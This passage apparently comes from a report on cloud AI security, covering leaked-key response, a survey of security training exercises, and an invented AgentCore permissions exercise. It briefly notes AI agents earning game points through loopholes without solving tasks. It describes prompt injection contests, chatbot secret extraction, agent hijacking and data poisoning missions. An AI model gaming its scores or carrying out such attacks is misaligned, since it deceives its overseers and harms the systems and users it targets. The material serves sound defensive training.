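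Truffle Security could read the budget settings of 2,754 accounts with leaked keys, and only 9.5% had a budget alert. Many of these accounts seem to be abandoned experiments, with median spending of three cents in July 2026, so the figure is weak evidence about active companies. A $10 alert works well in an abandoned account because any real spending there is suspicious.

A budget alert can come too late in an active account. If the victim Google described had received one after eight hours, the thief would already have made all 500,000 calls. An alert sent on a Saturday also doesn't help if nobody reads it until Monday.

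AWS customers can set a CloudWatch alarm to trigger an automatic action, so the shop could have one run a small program that denies Bedrock access to any identity whose calls exceed three times their usual hourly peak. If the cutoff took five minutes, a thief making 17 calls a second would make about 5,200 calls, costing roughly $1,700 at the coding agent's price.

The cut-off would also stop the chatbot if a popular sale brought in an unusual number of customers. The shop may accept this for a test account but prefer a call to an on-duty engineer for its website. It could also send all model requests through a gateway that refuses them once an application has spent its daily budget. A thief with the AWS credentials behind the gateway could still call Bedrock directly, so the gateway doesn't replace the other controls.

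### Responding to a leaked key

AWS sometimes discovers a leaked key before its owner does. It then attaches the AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine policy to the user and notifies the owner. Truffle Security found this policy on 929 of 7,590 users whose leaked keys still worked. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that the policy still allows many damaging actions. An owner who sees the policy should respond as if a thief already has the key.

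For catalogue-test, the shop should work in this order:

1. Cut off the user. The shop deactivates the leaked access key and attaches a policy to catalogue-test that denies every action. Deactivating the key isn't enough, because an intruder may have created a Bedrock API key for the same user, and that is a separate credential. If the leaked credentials belonged to the chatbot, the shop would do the same and accept a short outage.

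2. Check that the spending has stopped. The shop looks for new model calls in every region. If another identity is making them, the shop temporarily denies Bedrock to the whole account while it investigates.

3. Save the evidence. CloudTrail's default history goes back only 90 days, so the shop copies the relevant events to a separate account, along with any invocation logs.

4. Find out what else the intruder did. The shop searches for everything catalogue-test did and for any users, roles or keys it created, then searches for what those did in turn. A list of current users isn't enough, since an attacker who "burns and rotates" deletes accounts after using them. The search should also cover agents, Lambda functions, logging settings and quotas. In Google's cases, intruders searched code, databases and access logs for further credentials.

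5. Remove the intruder's changes. The shop deletes the new identities and restores any altered agents to a version it trusts. It then replaces every password and key that the intruder could have read, starting with those that give access to customer data.

6. Contact the provider. The shop reports the theft to AWS, answers any questions about abuse and asks whether AWS will reduce the charges. It shouldn't count on a refund.

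7. Fix the cause. The developer removes the key from the code and gives the program a role with temporary credentials. Deleting the key from GitHub doesn't make it safe to use again, because other people may have copied it. Truffle Security found 43% of its leaked keys in more than one place.

8. Test the result. The assessor tries the old key, which AWS should refuse, and then runs the program with its new role. The shop keeps a close watch on model calls for several weeks in case the intruder left behind a credential that nobody found.

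## Choosing a hands-on exercise

Suppose the furniture shop wants its own staff to do these checks. Someone who reads IAM policies well may never have searched a CloudTrail log, and someone who is good at tricking chatbots may not know what an IAM role is. The shop should first decide which checks each person will do, then look for an exercise that has players do those checks.

### Four kinds of exercise

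| Kind | What the player does | What it trains | What the player needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot game | Types messages that make a model break its rules | Prompt injection | A browser, or a laptop that can run a small model |
| Guided lab | Follows instructions in a real cloud account | Recognising and fixing a known fault | Usually an account that the organiser supplies |
| Self-deployed environment | Attacks a deliberately weak system without step-by-step instructions | Finding a fault and following it to its target | An empty cloud account with administrator rights |
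| Log exercise | Traces an intruder's actions through records | Detection and investigation | Logs that the organiser supplies |

An intern could play a chatbot game on their first day. Someone who will review access roles should do a guided lab and then practice in an environment they deploy themselves, because completing a lab by following instructions doesn't show that they could find the fault alone. An engineer who answers alerts needs an exercise that uses logs.

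### Where the exercises came from

Cloud security games grew out of research on permissions. In 2018, Spencer Gietzen listed 21 AWS permissions or combinations of permissions that let a user gain more access, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud*. Datadog's own catalogue now lists more than 60 ways to do this. Rhino Security Labs, a penetration testing company, built CloudGoat so that people could practise attacks like these. The first version put many weaknesses into a single AWS environment. CloudGoat 2 lets players create one scenario at a time, as Rhino Security Labs' *Introduction to CloudGoat 2* explains.

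A separate set of contests developed around attacking machine-learning models. In 2022, the AI Village, a community of data scientists and hackers, ran one with NVIDIA's security testers at the DEF CON 30 hacking conference. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* reports that more than 3,000 people from over 70 countries took part. They had a month to solve 22 challenges on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

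In one challenge, players could send images to a model and see how it classified them, but they couldn't see its training data. They had to work out which images the model had learned from, and those images spelled out the flag. Some players generated images at random. Others guessed that the organisers had used EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten letters and digits, and tried images from it.

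Nobody solved another challenge, Crop2, before the contest ended. Players had to reconstruct an image used to poison a model, and there were over 800 billion possibilities. The organisers then released hints, including one about where the image's colours probably came from, which cut the possibilities to hundreds of thousands, and a competitor solved the challenge within hours.

The contest's servers are off, but the challenge descriptions and several competitors' solutions are still online. They are more useful to the shop's data scientist than to someone learning to review IAM policies, because the challenges were about attacking models.

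### Chatbot games and the other AI Goats

In Prompt Airlines, the player talks to an airline's customer-service chatbot and tries to get a free ticket. Wiz's *Introducing the Prompt Airlines CTF* says that players need no coding or technical skills. Each stage shows a different weakness, and anyone who finishes receives a certificate that looks like a flight ticket.

Prompt Airlines, which Wiz calls a cloud security game, would help the shop's managers understand why the refund limit had to move from the returns agent's instructions into the code of its refund tool. However, the player works only in the chat window and never sees a role, a policy or a log.

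Two projects named AI Goat also centre on chatbots and are easy to confuse with Orca's AI Goat, which runs on AWS. AI Security Consortium's *AI Goat* is an online shop that runs entirely on the player's laptop, using Ollama and a small language model. It has nine guided labs and nine capture-the-flag challenges. Players can add false documents to the chatbot's knowledge base and see how its answers change. They can also repeat an attack at three levels of defence, from no protection to a full set of guardrails, so it suits developers who have to choose filters.

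The project's website describes the labs in one place as covering seven of the ten categories on the OWASP list for language-model applications, and in another as covering all ten. An instructor who needs a particular category should check the labs themselves.

The older *ai-goat* (2023) by the developer dhammon also runs locally and has two challenges. In the first, a chatbot has instructions to keep a secret. In the second, a chatbot looks up the titles of web pages, and the player has to work out what else it can reach on the network. According to the instructions, the model sometimes invents a flag, so players have to check each one on the scoring page. The project needs no cloud account, although one public list of AI security resources describes it as "built on AWS".

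Both projects teach useful lessons about language models. Neither can teach cloud permissions, because the player has no cloud account to examine.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, offers a more technical set of 11 team challenges, described in *Expose vulnerabilities in real-world AI systems with new CTF Pack*. The first seven cover prompt injection, agent manipulation and attacks on MCP servers, and the company considers them suitable for ordinary penetration testers. The last four require knowledge of machine learning. For example, players alter an input so that a model misclassifies it, or plant hidden behaviour in a model that several organisations are training together. The pack would suit a team that already tests web applications, but the description doesn't mention IAM or any cloud provider.

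### Guided labs in a cloud account

A guided lab is the quickest way to see one cloud fault in detail. The training company Cybr added its first AI security lab in October 2025, according to its *Cloud and AI Security Hands-On Labs Added October 2025* (2025). The trainee starts with few permissions and sends code to an AgentCore code interpreter whose role has too many. The same fault let the furniture shop's returns agent reach supplier contracts. The trainee uses the interpreter to copy files from S3, then learns how to narrow its role. The lab also compares the interpreter's public and sandbox network modes.

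This lab is well suited to someone who will review agents, because it uses the same service and permissions as the real work. However, it covers only one fault, which its title reveals.

AWS has a broader workshop called Securing Generative AI Applications on AWS. Staff from AWS and Wiz teach participants to test applications built on Bedrock, both by hand and with automated tools. AWS rates it intermediate to advanced.

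*SEC545*, a five-day course sold by the SANS Institute, lists 20 labs, including ones on Bedrock, SageMaker, MCP servers and model files that run code when a program loads them. Students build AI systems over four days. On the last day, they play a capture-the-flag game in which they have to find and fix the weaknesses in those systems. Most of the other exercises described here reward only the attack.

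SANS rates SEC545 as advanced and expects students to know the basics of Linux, AWS and containers. It also says that the course is "not a general cloud infrastructure security course", so someone who has never read an IAM policy should learn that elsewhere first.

SANS gives students a temporary AWS account. Students who use their own account should expect to pay roughly $30 a day, according to SANS Institute's *SEC545 Cloud Security Simulator Setup Guide*. At that rate, a student who forgot to run the clean-up script for a month would owe AWS about $900.

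### Orca's AI Goat

Orca Security released its AI Goat in August 2024 and demonstrated it at that year's DEF CON. AI Goat is an online shop for soft toys whose machine-learning features run on SageMaker. The player deploys it with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from text files and can later delete them all.

The shop has three missions:

| Mission | Where the player starts | Goal | What the player practises |
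|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | A search page that accepts a picture and finds similar toys | Read sensitive files on the machine behind the endpoint | Treating a model endpoint as an ordinary machine that runs other people's software |
| Data poisoning | Personal recommendations on the shopping-cart page | Make the model recommend the Orca toy | Tracing what a model learns from and who can change it |
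| Output integrity | A filter that checks customers' comments | Post the forbidden word "pwned" on the Orca toy's page | Checking how a website uses a model's verdict |

The data-poisoning mission resembles the fraud in which a furniture shop employee marks returned beds as kept. A player who has done this mission should be quicker to ask who can write to the shop's order history.

Unlike most chatbot games, the output-integrity mission teaches players to study the whole application as well as the model. A filter may recognise every bad comment and still fail to protect the website, because the website also has to receive the filter's output and act on it correctly.

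Orca says that AI Goat includes all ten risks on OWASP's machine-learning list, but only three of them have a mission. There is no mission for stealing a model, for example. Permissions are also a smaller part of AI Goat than of CloudGoat. They may help a player reach a goal, but none of the three goals is to gain a stronger role.

Players can deploy AI Goat in two ways. In the automated method, the player copies the project to their own GitHub account, stores an AWS access key there as a secret and starts a workflow. The key needs administrator rights, so anyone who stole it would control the AWS account. In the manual method, the player runs Terraform from their own computer. The manual method is better for most people because it avoids giving the key to GitHub and can work with temporary credentials.

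With either method, the AWS account should contain only AI Goat. Orca warns players to keep the exercise away from important systems and recommends deleting it afterwards. The software is free, but AWS charges for the resources while they run, so the player should check the next bill for anything that wasn't deleted. Players should avoid browsing the project's files, which contain the solutions.

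AI Goat is becoming dated. *Orca Security Creates Environment for AI Security Training* reported that Orca Security planned to add other AI platforms, but its *Open Source Projects by Orca* still describes an environment that runs only on SageMaker. AI Goat also predates AgentCore, and none of its missions involves an agent. It remains a good choice for people who look after training data and models.

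### Practising on permissions and agents

Rhino Security Labs' *CloudGoat* now includes AI services in two of its 25 listed scenarios. Sonrai Security contributed both, and both are rated medium difficulty.

In `agentcore_identity_confusion`, the player receives credentials that can manage AgentCore code interpreters and has to reach a flag in a Bedrock knowledge base. In `bedrock_agent_hijacking`, the player can invoke a Bedrock agent and update Lambda functions, and has to find out how the agent gets its information, then use that to recover a flag from S3. Nobody tells the player which permission matters, so these scenarios test someone who already knows the basics better than a guided lab does.

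A beginner should start with `iam_enum_basics`, an easy scenario in which the player searches one user's policies, groups and roles for five flags. A review of the chatbot's role begins the same way, although the scenario doesn't involve AI. In `cloud_breach_s3`, the player uses a misconfigured web server to get credentials from the metadata service, a weakness that also affects model gateways.

CloudGoat never uses the player's default AWS login, which makes it harder to deploy a scenario in a production account by accident. It can also allow only the player's IP address to reach the vulnerable systems. However, it can delete only the resources it created. In `agentcore_identity_confusion`, players may have to create some themselves, and they have to remove these by hand.

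Players can also use a scenario to test a defence. The testing firm Software Secured completed 16 AWS scenarios in an unrestricted account, including two on Bedrock and AgentCore. Its article *AWS Privilege Escalation* reports that all 16 attacks failed in a second account with service control policies. Software Secured worked with Sonrai, whose product applied those policies, and the article doesn't report how much legitimate work they would also have blocked. Players can still usefully copy the method by recovering a flag, writing a policy to stop the attack, then deploying the scenario again and retrying the attack. The article is best read after attempting the two AI scenarios because it explains their solutions.

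Anyone who wants more practice with permissions can use Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), a collection of more than 100 vulnerable AWS environments. Each has hints, a full solution and a script that carries out the attack. One lab gives practice in following a chain of permissions, which an assessor has to do to find attack paths. The learner works out who can read the files in a storage bucket. Only one role has direct permission, but a user can take on a first role, use it to take on a second, and use that to take on the role with permission. The correct answer is therefore the user and all three roles.

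A company can also use the scripts to test its scanner by deploying a lab and checking whether the scanner reports the whole route or only one of the faults along it. Datadog's announcement doesn't mention Bedrock or SageMaker, so an instructor who needs them should search the lab catalogue first.

### Exercises built on logs

Breach at the Beach is a free, four-stage exercise in which the player, as a cat named Pixel, follows an intruder through Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages identities for Microsoft's cloud. Varonis' *Breach At The Beach* says that the company's researchers based the techniques on cases in customers' systems.

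Players work through raw logs and learn how an intruder can take over identities that belong to software, including AI agents. Because the intruder uses legitimate features, players have to decide whether an ordinary-looking action makes sense for that identity, and checking for broken settings isn't enough. The furniture shop would face the same decision if its chatbot's role suddenly listed every model in an account. The exercise also introduces records from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, a type of record many security staff never see at work.

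Varonis designed the challenges to keep players from having a language model solve them, but it doesn't report testing this. Even if models couldn't solve them in early 2026, current ones might. An instructor can check this by trying the exercise with a recent model first. Varonis recommends the exercise for every security role, but people who tried an early version at a conference found it hard.

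Google Cloud's *Defending AI Workloads* describes a classroom game for people with advanced technical skills. Participants look for undeclared AI, narrow permissions on Vertex AI and detect suspicious activity in data pipelines. These tasks closely match an assessor's work, but participants do them with Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring product. A team that doesn't use it would have to work out the equivalent steps in its own tools.

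People who need more practice with logs can take a longer course, such as SANS Institute's *SEC541*. In its 34 labs, students find attacks in AWS and Azure logs and then write rules to detect them.

### What AWS's events and other SANS courses cover

AWS runs team competitions called GameDay and Jam, both of which now use AI services. GameDay events are free. In one called Secret Agentic Unicorns, teams work with Bedrock models and agents in a live AWS environment. In another, they use AWS Security Agent to run automated penetration tests. AWS says that GameDay challenges can include security incidents, but it describes the AI games mostly as a way to build things and try AWS products.

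The Jams that Virginia Tech (2025) offered in a course on generative AI were similar. Students practised writing prompts, searching documents with a model and building agents on Bedrock. This is useful preparation for someone who has never used Bedrock, since it is hard to find faults in a service without understanding it. A team that wants to practise finding faults should ask the organiser what the challenges involve before booking.

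SANS Institute's *SEC536* teaches penetration testing of AI systems, and SANS has updated SEC549, its course for cloud security architects, to cover designs that use AI. SEC588 is an option for testers who mainly need cloud skills. SANS Institute's *SEC588 Course Update* (2025) lists 24 labs across AWS, Azure, Microsoft 365 and Kubernetes, a system for running containers. A new lab covers misusing AWS roles.

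Beginners who aren't ready for any of these can start with a free general game, SANS Institute's *Holiday Hack Cybersecurity Challenge 2026* (2026), which has challenges for every skill level.

### Which weaknesses each exercise covers

"Yes" means players work directly on the weakness in an AI system or its cloud account. "Partly" means they practise something closely related, such as using a stolen cloud key that doesn't give access to a model. A dash means the organiser's description doesn't mention the weakness. The data column includes model files.

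| Exercise | Permissions | Agents | Endpoints | Data | Stolen keys | Cost | Level | Latest known date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz: Prompt Airlines | – | Partly | – | – | – | Free | Beginner | None given |
| AI Security Consortium: AI Goat | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | Free | Beginner and above | None given |
| dhammon: ai-goat | – | Partly | – | – | – | Free | Not stated | Changed August 2024 |
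| Hack The Box: AI pack | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Not stated | Intermediate to advanced | None given |
| Cybr: AgentCore lab | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – | Not stated | Not stated | Added October 2025 |
| SANS Institute: SEC545 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Paid | Advanced | None given |
| Orca Security: AI Goat | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | – | Free, plus AWS charges | Not stated | Released August 2024 |
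| Rhino Security Labs: CloudGoat | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | Free, plus cloud charges | Easy to hard | None given |
| Datadog Security Labs: Pathfinding Labs | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | – | Free, plus AWS charges | Not stated | Released May 2026 |
| Varonis: Breach at the Beach | Partly | Yes | – | – | Partly | Free | Hard | Page updated June 2026 |
| Google Cloud: Defending AI Workloads | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Not stated | Advanced | None given |

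Most of these dates show when an exercise was released, and its organiser may have since stopped maintaining it. Cloud providers retire models and change default settings, and either can break a scenario or remove its planted weakness. Before booking a class, the instructor should check the project for recent changes and complete the exercise in a new account.

The biggest gap is stolen access to models. No exercise in the table covers finding a thief's model calls in CloudTrail, estimating the cost and cutting off the key. CloudGoat players use other people's credentials, and Breach at the Beach players investigate compromised identities, but neither exercise is about a rising token bill.

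Open endpoints are almost as neglected. No exercise here has players search a company's addresses for a forgotten Ollama server or test whether a LiteLLM gateway accepts the example key. A beginner could do this work, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

Coverage also varies by provider. Most of the exercises that involve a cloud account use AWS. Google's workshop covers permissions on Vertex AI, but none of the exercises has players find out what a Google service agent can read. A team that needs practice in any of these areas will probably have to build its own exercise.

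## Building and running an exercise on cloud AI

An organiser who can't find a suitable exercise can build a small one. The difficult parts are ensuring that players can reach the flag only by using the skill the exercise teaches, and isolating the deliberately vulnerable system from real ones.

### From one skill to a finished task

1. Choose one skill. "Understand IAM" is too broad for an afternoon, but a player can learn to work out which resources a policy covers, and an organiser can check it.

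2. Plant one fault that requires the skill. rCTF's *Common mistakes*, a guide from the makers of a program for running these games, advises against joining two unrelated ideas in one task, because a stuck player can't tell whether they are on the right track for either.

3. Place the flag where only that skill leads, then look for shortcuts. The flag might also appear in a log or in the files that deploy the exercise. Very Good Ventures' *Designing AI to Fail* describes how Andy Gibel, an engineering leader at Yum! Brands, had a group of AI agents try to earn points in his game without solving anything. They found a steady stream of holes.

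4. Write a solution script and hints. Visalom, Deaconescu and Rughinis (2026), in *Automating the Secure Deployment of CTF Challenges with LLMs*, count the script as part of a complete challenge because organisers can run it to test a new deployment quickly.

5. Test with someone new. rCTF's *Challenge design* recommends two testers per task. The organiser should watch without helping and note where each tester stops. If a tester can progress only by guessing what the author had in mind, the task is unclear rather than difficult.

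6. Run it. Before players arrive, the organiser rehearses everything from login to scoring on the network they will use. Some venues put every laptop behind one internet address, so a limit per address could block the whole class.

7. Discuss it. Players explain how they found the fault and how they would fix it in a real account.

8. Remove everything and check that it has gone.

Automation makes the fifth and sixth steps much easier to repeat. *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026) reviews 20 years of contests at the Technical University of Berlin, where at least two people used to spend several days preparing for each contest. A script can now create everything the day before. Organisers should still leave spare time for faults in the tasks and infrastructure, as *Cyber Taxi* (2021) advises.

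### Keeping the exercise away from real systems

An exercise left running can give an intruder a way into a company. Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks* reports that researchers at Pentera, which sells security testing software, found 1,926 deliberately vulnerable applications open to the internet. They traced 109 sets of exposed credentials to cloud identities, some with administrator rights over a whole account. About 20% of the copies of one application, DVWA, contained traces of malicious activity, most often a cryptocurrency miner. In its press release, Pentera (2026) applies the 20% figure to all the exposed environments, not just to copies of DVWA.

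The exercise needs its own cloud account, with no network connection to production, no shared passwords and no role that production trusts. The organiser can test this by trying to take on a production role from the exercise account. A service control policy should block services that the exercise doesn't need. If players will run code on a machine and the exercise isn't about the metadata service, the organiser should also block that service and test the block from inside the players' container.

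An exercise can overspend even with a spending cap. AWS's Innovation Sandbox lends people temporary accounts with budgets. According to AWS's *Manager Guide*, the system can send an alert, freeze an account or wipe it when spending reaches a chosen amount. But it checks only once an hour, and AWS's cost data may be up to a day old. Freezing an account shuts out the player but leaves the resources running, so charges continue.

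A gateway limits model calls more firmly. The organiser puts the gateway in a separate exercise account, gives each player's copy its own key and allowance, and blocks direct calls to Bedrock from the players' accounts.

An exercise should use only invented data. Pentera found real user data in several environments labelled as training or development. Changing the names in real order records isn't enough, because an address or an unusual purchase can still identify a customer.

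Players also need limits on what they can create, because otherwise anyone who can start machines could start expensive ones. If players can both edit a role and assume it, they can give themselves any permission that the role's permissions boundary allows. The boundary should therefore allow only what the exercise needs, and players must not be able to remove it.

As with CloudGoat, deleting the exercise with Terraform leaves behind anything that players added. Innovation Sandbox instead runs AWS Nuke, a program that deletes everything users have created. AWS explains that the system then checks the account and quarantines it if anything is left. AWS's *Remove resources* warns that a quarantined account may still cost money. The organiser confirms that the teardown is complete by listing the remaining resources in every region, trying a player's old credentials, and checking the account's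 charges a few days later.

### Design choices and what they cost

A shared environment is easier to set up, but players can spoil the exercise for one another. For example, a player who plants a false entry in an agent's memory changes what the next player finds. Separate accounts avoid this but take more preparation. New accounts often have low quotas, so rCTF recommends requesting increases at least two weeks ahead. Innovation Sandbox can automatically build the same environment in each account it lends. Twenty players in teams of four need only five accounts, though quieter members may get less practice.

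With a fixed flag, the organiser needs only one correct answer, but one player can pass it to everyone. Giving each player a different flag lets the organiser see who shared theirs, although the scoring program then needs a record of which flag belongs to whom. In some contests, organisers replace the flags every round so that teams have to automate their attacks, which is unnecessary in a beginners' class.

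Many contests lower a task's points as more players solve it. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, from the documentation of a popular scoring program, gives the formula:

points = initial + (minimum − initial) × (solves ÷ decay)²

"Decay" is the number of solves at which a task reaches its minimum value. If a task starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20, it is worth 475 points after five solves, 400 after ten and 100 after 20. The lower value also applies to players who have already solved the task.

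Other contests reduce a task's value more steeply as teams solve it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt injection contest that multiplied a task's value by 0.85 for each team that solved it, leaving about 20% after ten teams. The organisers also rewarded the earliest solvers more.

Points that fall as more players solve a task correct an organiser's bad guess about its difficulty, and *Cyber Taxi* found that they made the real difficulty easier to judge. But they also give players a reason to hope that their colleagues fail. Fixed points are better in a class, where the organiser can learn the difficulty from the solving times. The organiser has to choose a task's scoring method before anyone solves it, because rCTF won't switch the method afterwards, according to its *Scoring*.

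Charging points for hints encourages players to think before asking for help. However, CTFd's *Free or paid hints that users can unlock* explains that a score can't go below zero, so players with no points, who most need a hint, can't buy one. CTFd suggests starting with a very easy task that gives everyone some points to spend. An organiser can also make the first hint for each task free.

An exercise that ends with the attack is simpler to build, and attack-only contests now outnumber those in which teams also defend their own systems. But an assessor also has to recommend fixes that don't break anything. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a machine-learning security conference in which teams wrote defences for a secret string before the attacks began. In a company class, attacking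 first works well, because players who have just exploited a fault know what their repair has to stop. The organiser then needs a program that tests whether the repair stops the attack and whether the system still works normally.

### When the same prompt works only sometimes

A model may follow a hostile prompt once and ignore it the next time, whereas AWS consistently denies a forbidden request from the same role. In LLMail-Inject, players wrote e-mails meant to make an AI assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The organisers set a fixed starting value for the random choices, but one model, Phi-3, still gave varying results. Making it always choose the most likely word caused faults such as endless repetition. Phi-3 also sometimes wrote its request to the e-mail tool in the wrong format, which could make a good attack fail. The organisers therefore let teams send the same prompt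 again without a penalty.

An attack succeeded only if the assistant called the e-mail tool with the right recipient and text. A program could check this, so nobody had to judge the model's wording. After each attempt, players learned separately whether the assistant had retrieved their e-mail, whether the e-mail had got past the defences, and which parts of the tool call were correct. Fewer than 1% of the first phase's 370,724 submissions met every condition, so with only a pass or fail result, most players would not have known what to change.

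Gibel solved a similar problem in a murder mystery in which players question AI characters. When a character is ready to reveal something, the model outputs a fixed code word instead of the answer. The server checks the player's progress before it shows the answer, so a player can't get it early by tricking the model. The same method protects a flag. If the flag is never in the model's prompt, the model can't leak it by accident, and the scoring program will reject any flag the model invents.

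Before the class, the organiser should run the intended solution many times. If the right prompt works 60% of the time, about eight of 20 players will see it fail on the first try, and some will abandon a correct idea. Three tries raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so the instructions should tell players to repeat a promising prompt. A prompt that fails one time in seven would still succeed in 20 out of 20 trials about 5% of the time, so even that result doesn't prove that a solution is reliable.

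Prompt injection tasks also need a larger budget. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, teams that eventually succeeded averaged 89 attempts against a text classifier and 506 against a defence that used another model to judge the e-mails. At $0.0135 per attempt, the price of a short chat question in the earlier example, 20 players each making that many attempts would spend about $24 on the first task and $137 on the second, not including charges for the judging model.

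If the skill is something other than prompt injection, the organiser can avoid most of this by leaving the model out of the attack.

### An invented example: The Price of Oak

This exercise teaches players to work out which resources a policy covers. It uses a simplified version of the overly broad role that Unit 42 found in AWS's AgentCore toolkit. It leaves out the search for a memory ID in a container image because that requires a different skill.

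#### The story

A rival has learned exactly what the furniture shop pays for oak. Only the purchasing agent discusses prices, and it talks only to staff and suppliers. The delivery agent talks to anyone. The player gets permission to read the delivery agent's policy and take on its role, as if an attacker had already hijacked the agent. The policy includes this statement:

```json
{
  "Sid": "RememberCustomers",
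  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListMemories",
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListActors",
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListSessions",
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

Each player has a separate account because the planted fault would let players sharing one read the memories in one another's copies. Only the delivery agent has to run. The purchasing and returns agents are just memories filled with invented conversations. A setup this small is practical to create for each player, since Torkura built a two-agent environment, attacked it and removed it in about four minutes.

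#### Stages, points and hints

| Stage | Task | What the player submits | Points | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a conversation in the delivery agent's own memory, using the ID in the briefing | A flag in the conversation | 50 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Find the memory that the oak price could have come from | The memory's ID | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | Read the supplier's last message | A flag beside the price | 150 | 15 minutes |
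| Final task | Narrow the role without breaking the agent | The repaired policy | 200 | 40 minutes |

The class takes two hours, including a 10-minute briefing and a 20-minute discussion. The flags and memory IDs differ in every account, and wrong answers carry no penalty.

| Stage | Free hint | Hint for 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check whether you are using your own role or the agent's | None |
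| 2 | Compare the "Resource" line with the ID you used in stage 1 | The star covers every memory, and `ListMemories` returns their IDs |
| 3 | AgentCore files each conversation under an actor and a session | List the actors, then the sessions, then the events |
| Final task | Write down what the agent does with its memory when a customer sends a message | Keep `ListEvents` and `CreateEvent`, and allow them on one memory |

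Each stage opens when the player finishes the previous one. Anyone still stuck on stage 2 after 30 minutes gets the answer for no points, so that everyone has time for the repair.

#### The repair

The player can edit only the delivery agent's policy, within the role's permissions boundary. The agent saves each message with `CreateEvent` and reads earlier ones with `ListEvents`. One good repair is:

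```json
{
  "Sid": "RememberCustomers",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/delivery_mem-EXAMPLE"
}
```

A checking program waits a minute for AWS to apply the change, then takes on the delivery agent's role and tries to read the other two memories by their IDs. AWS should refuse both requests.

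Next, the program tests the agent by posing as a customer with order 1042 and giving it a random six-digit gate code. In a new session, the program asks the agent to add the code to the delivery, so the agent can find the code only in its memory. The agent passes if it calls the delivery tool with the right order number and code, whatever it writes to the customer. The program allows three tries. If the agent gets this right 95% of the time after a correct repair, it will fail all three tries in only about one in 8,000 tests. A random code is almost impossible to guess, even in three tries.

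Together, the tests catch two likely mistakes. Deleting the whole statement protects the oak price, but the agent can no longer retrieve the gate code. If a player removes only `ListMemories`, the agent still works, but its role can still read any memory by its ID. The program tests what the role can do instead of comparing the policy's text with a model answer, so it accepts sound repairs that the organiser didn't think of.

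Even after a good repair, the delivery agent can still read every customer's conversations in its own memory. Fixing that would make a good second exercise for experienced players. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists conditions that can limit event writes to a single actor or session. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced that a gateway can limit each logged-in user to their own data.

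#### The cost for 20 players

The three attack stages don't call a model. If each player sends the agent 30 messages and submits four policies during the repair, the total is at most 54 messages, because each submission needs up to six test messages. At two model calls per message and $0.0135 per call, the repair costs at most about $1.46 per player.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 20 × $1.46 | $29 |
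| AgentCore, gateway and logs | 20 × $2 | $40 |
| Two test players and one rehearsal | 3 × $3.46 | $10 |
| Total | | About $80 |

The $2 is a guess, which the organiser should replace with the actual charge from the rehearsal. The gateway stops each copy at $5 of model calls, so the calls will cost no more than about $115, even if someone leaves a script running in all 23 copies. The organiser's time will probably cost much more than the cloud services.

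#### Discussion and teardown

In the discussion, the organiser asks why removing `ListMemories` wasn't enough, then has players look for their own attack in CloudTrail. The logs will show that they listed memories, but not that they read conversations unless the organiser turned on the extra logging beforehand.

After the class, the organiser revokes the gateway keys, wipes the accounts and tries one player's old credentials, which AWS should refuse. The organiser also searches each account to confirm that no agents, memories or roles remain from the exercise. Three days later, they check the bills for new charges.

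## Measuring whether the training works

Suppose all 20 players finish The Price of Oak and say they enjoyed it. The furniture shop still doesn't know whether any of them would notice the same star in a real policy a month later. To judge the class, the shop has to separate four outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | A questionnaire after the class | People can enjoy a game that teaches them nothing |
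| Points scored | The scoreboard | Hints, teammates, earlier experience and AI all raise a score |
| Knowledge gained | New problems of the same kind, before and after the class | People also improve because they have seen the test format before |
| Faults found in real work | Reviews of real accounts | Nobody knows how many faults were there to find |

Enjoyment has some value, since people who like an exercise may practise more. But the shop is paying for the last outcome, which is the hardest to measure. If a trained assessor finds three faults in an account, those may be all the faults it had, or it may have had 30.

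A second assessor can help to estimate the total number of faults. Suppose two assessors check the same accounts separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second assessor found half of the faults that the first one found. If the second assessor also found half of all the faults, there are about 30, and the two assessors together have missed about five. The true total is probably higher, because a fault that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to spot too.

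### A study of two data-poisoning games

Published studies tend to measure the easier outcomes. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, begins with a survey of 12 professionals in security or machine learning. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Seven kept up with new threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, courses and blogs. None mentioned capture-the-flag games.

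The researchers then built two games about a fictional bakery and tried them on 15 students. Each student had 15 minutes for each game, answered questions for another 30 minutes and received $50.

In the first game, the player types sentences until a model recognises six kinds of product with more than 80% confidence. This shows that a user's input can retrain a model, but the player is improving the model rather than attacking it. In the second game, the player carries out a poisoning attack. A chatbot learns from customers' messages, and the player sends it misleading ones until it mistakes the bakery's best-selling cookie for something else.

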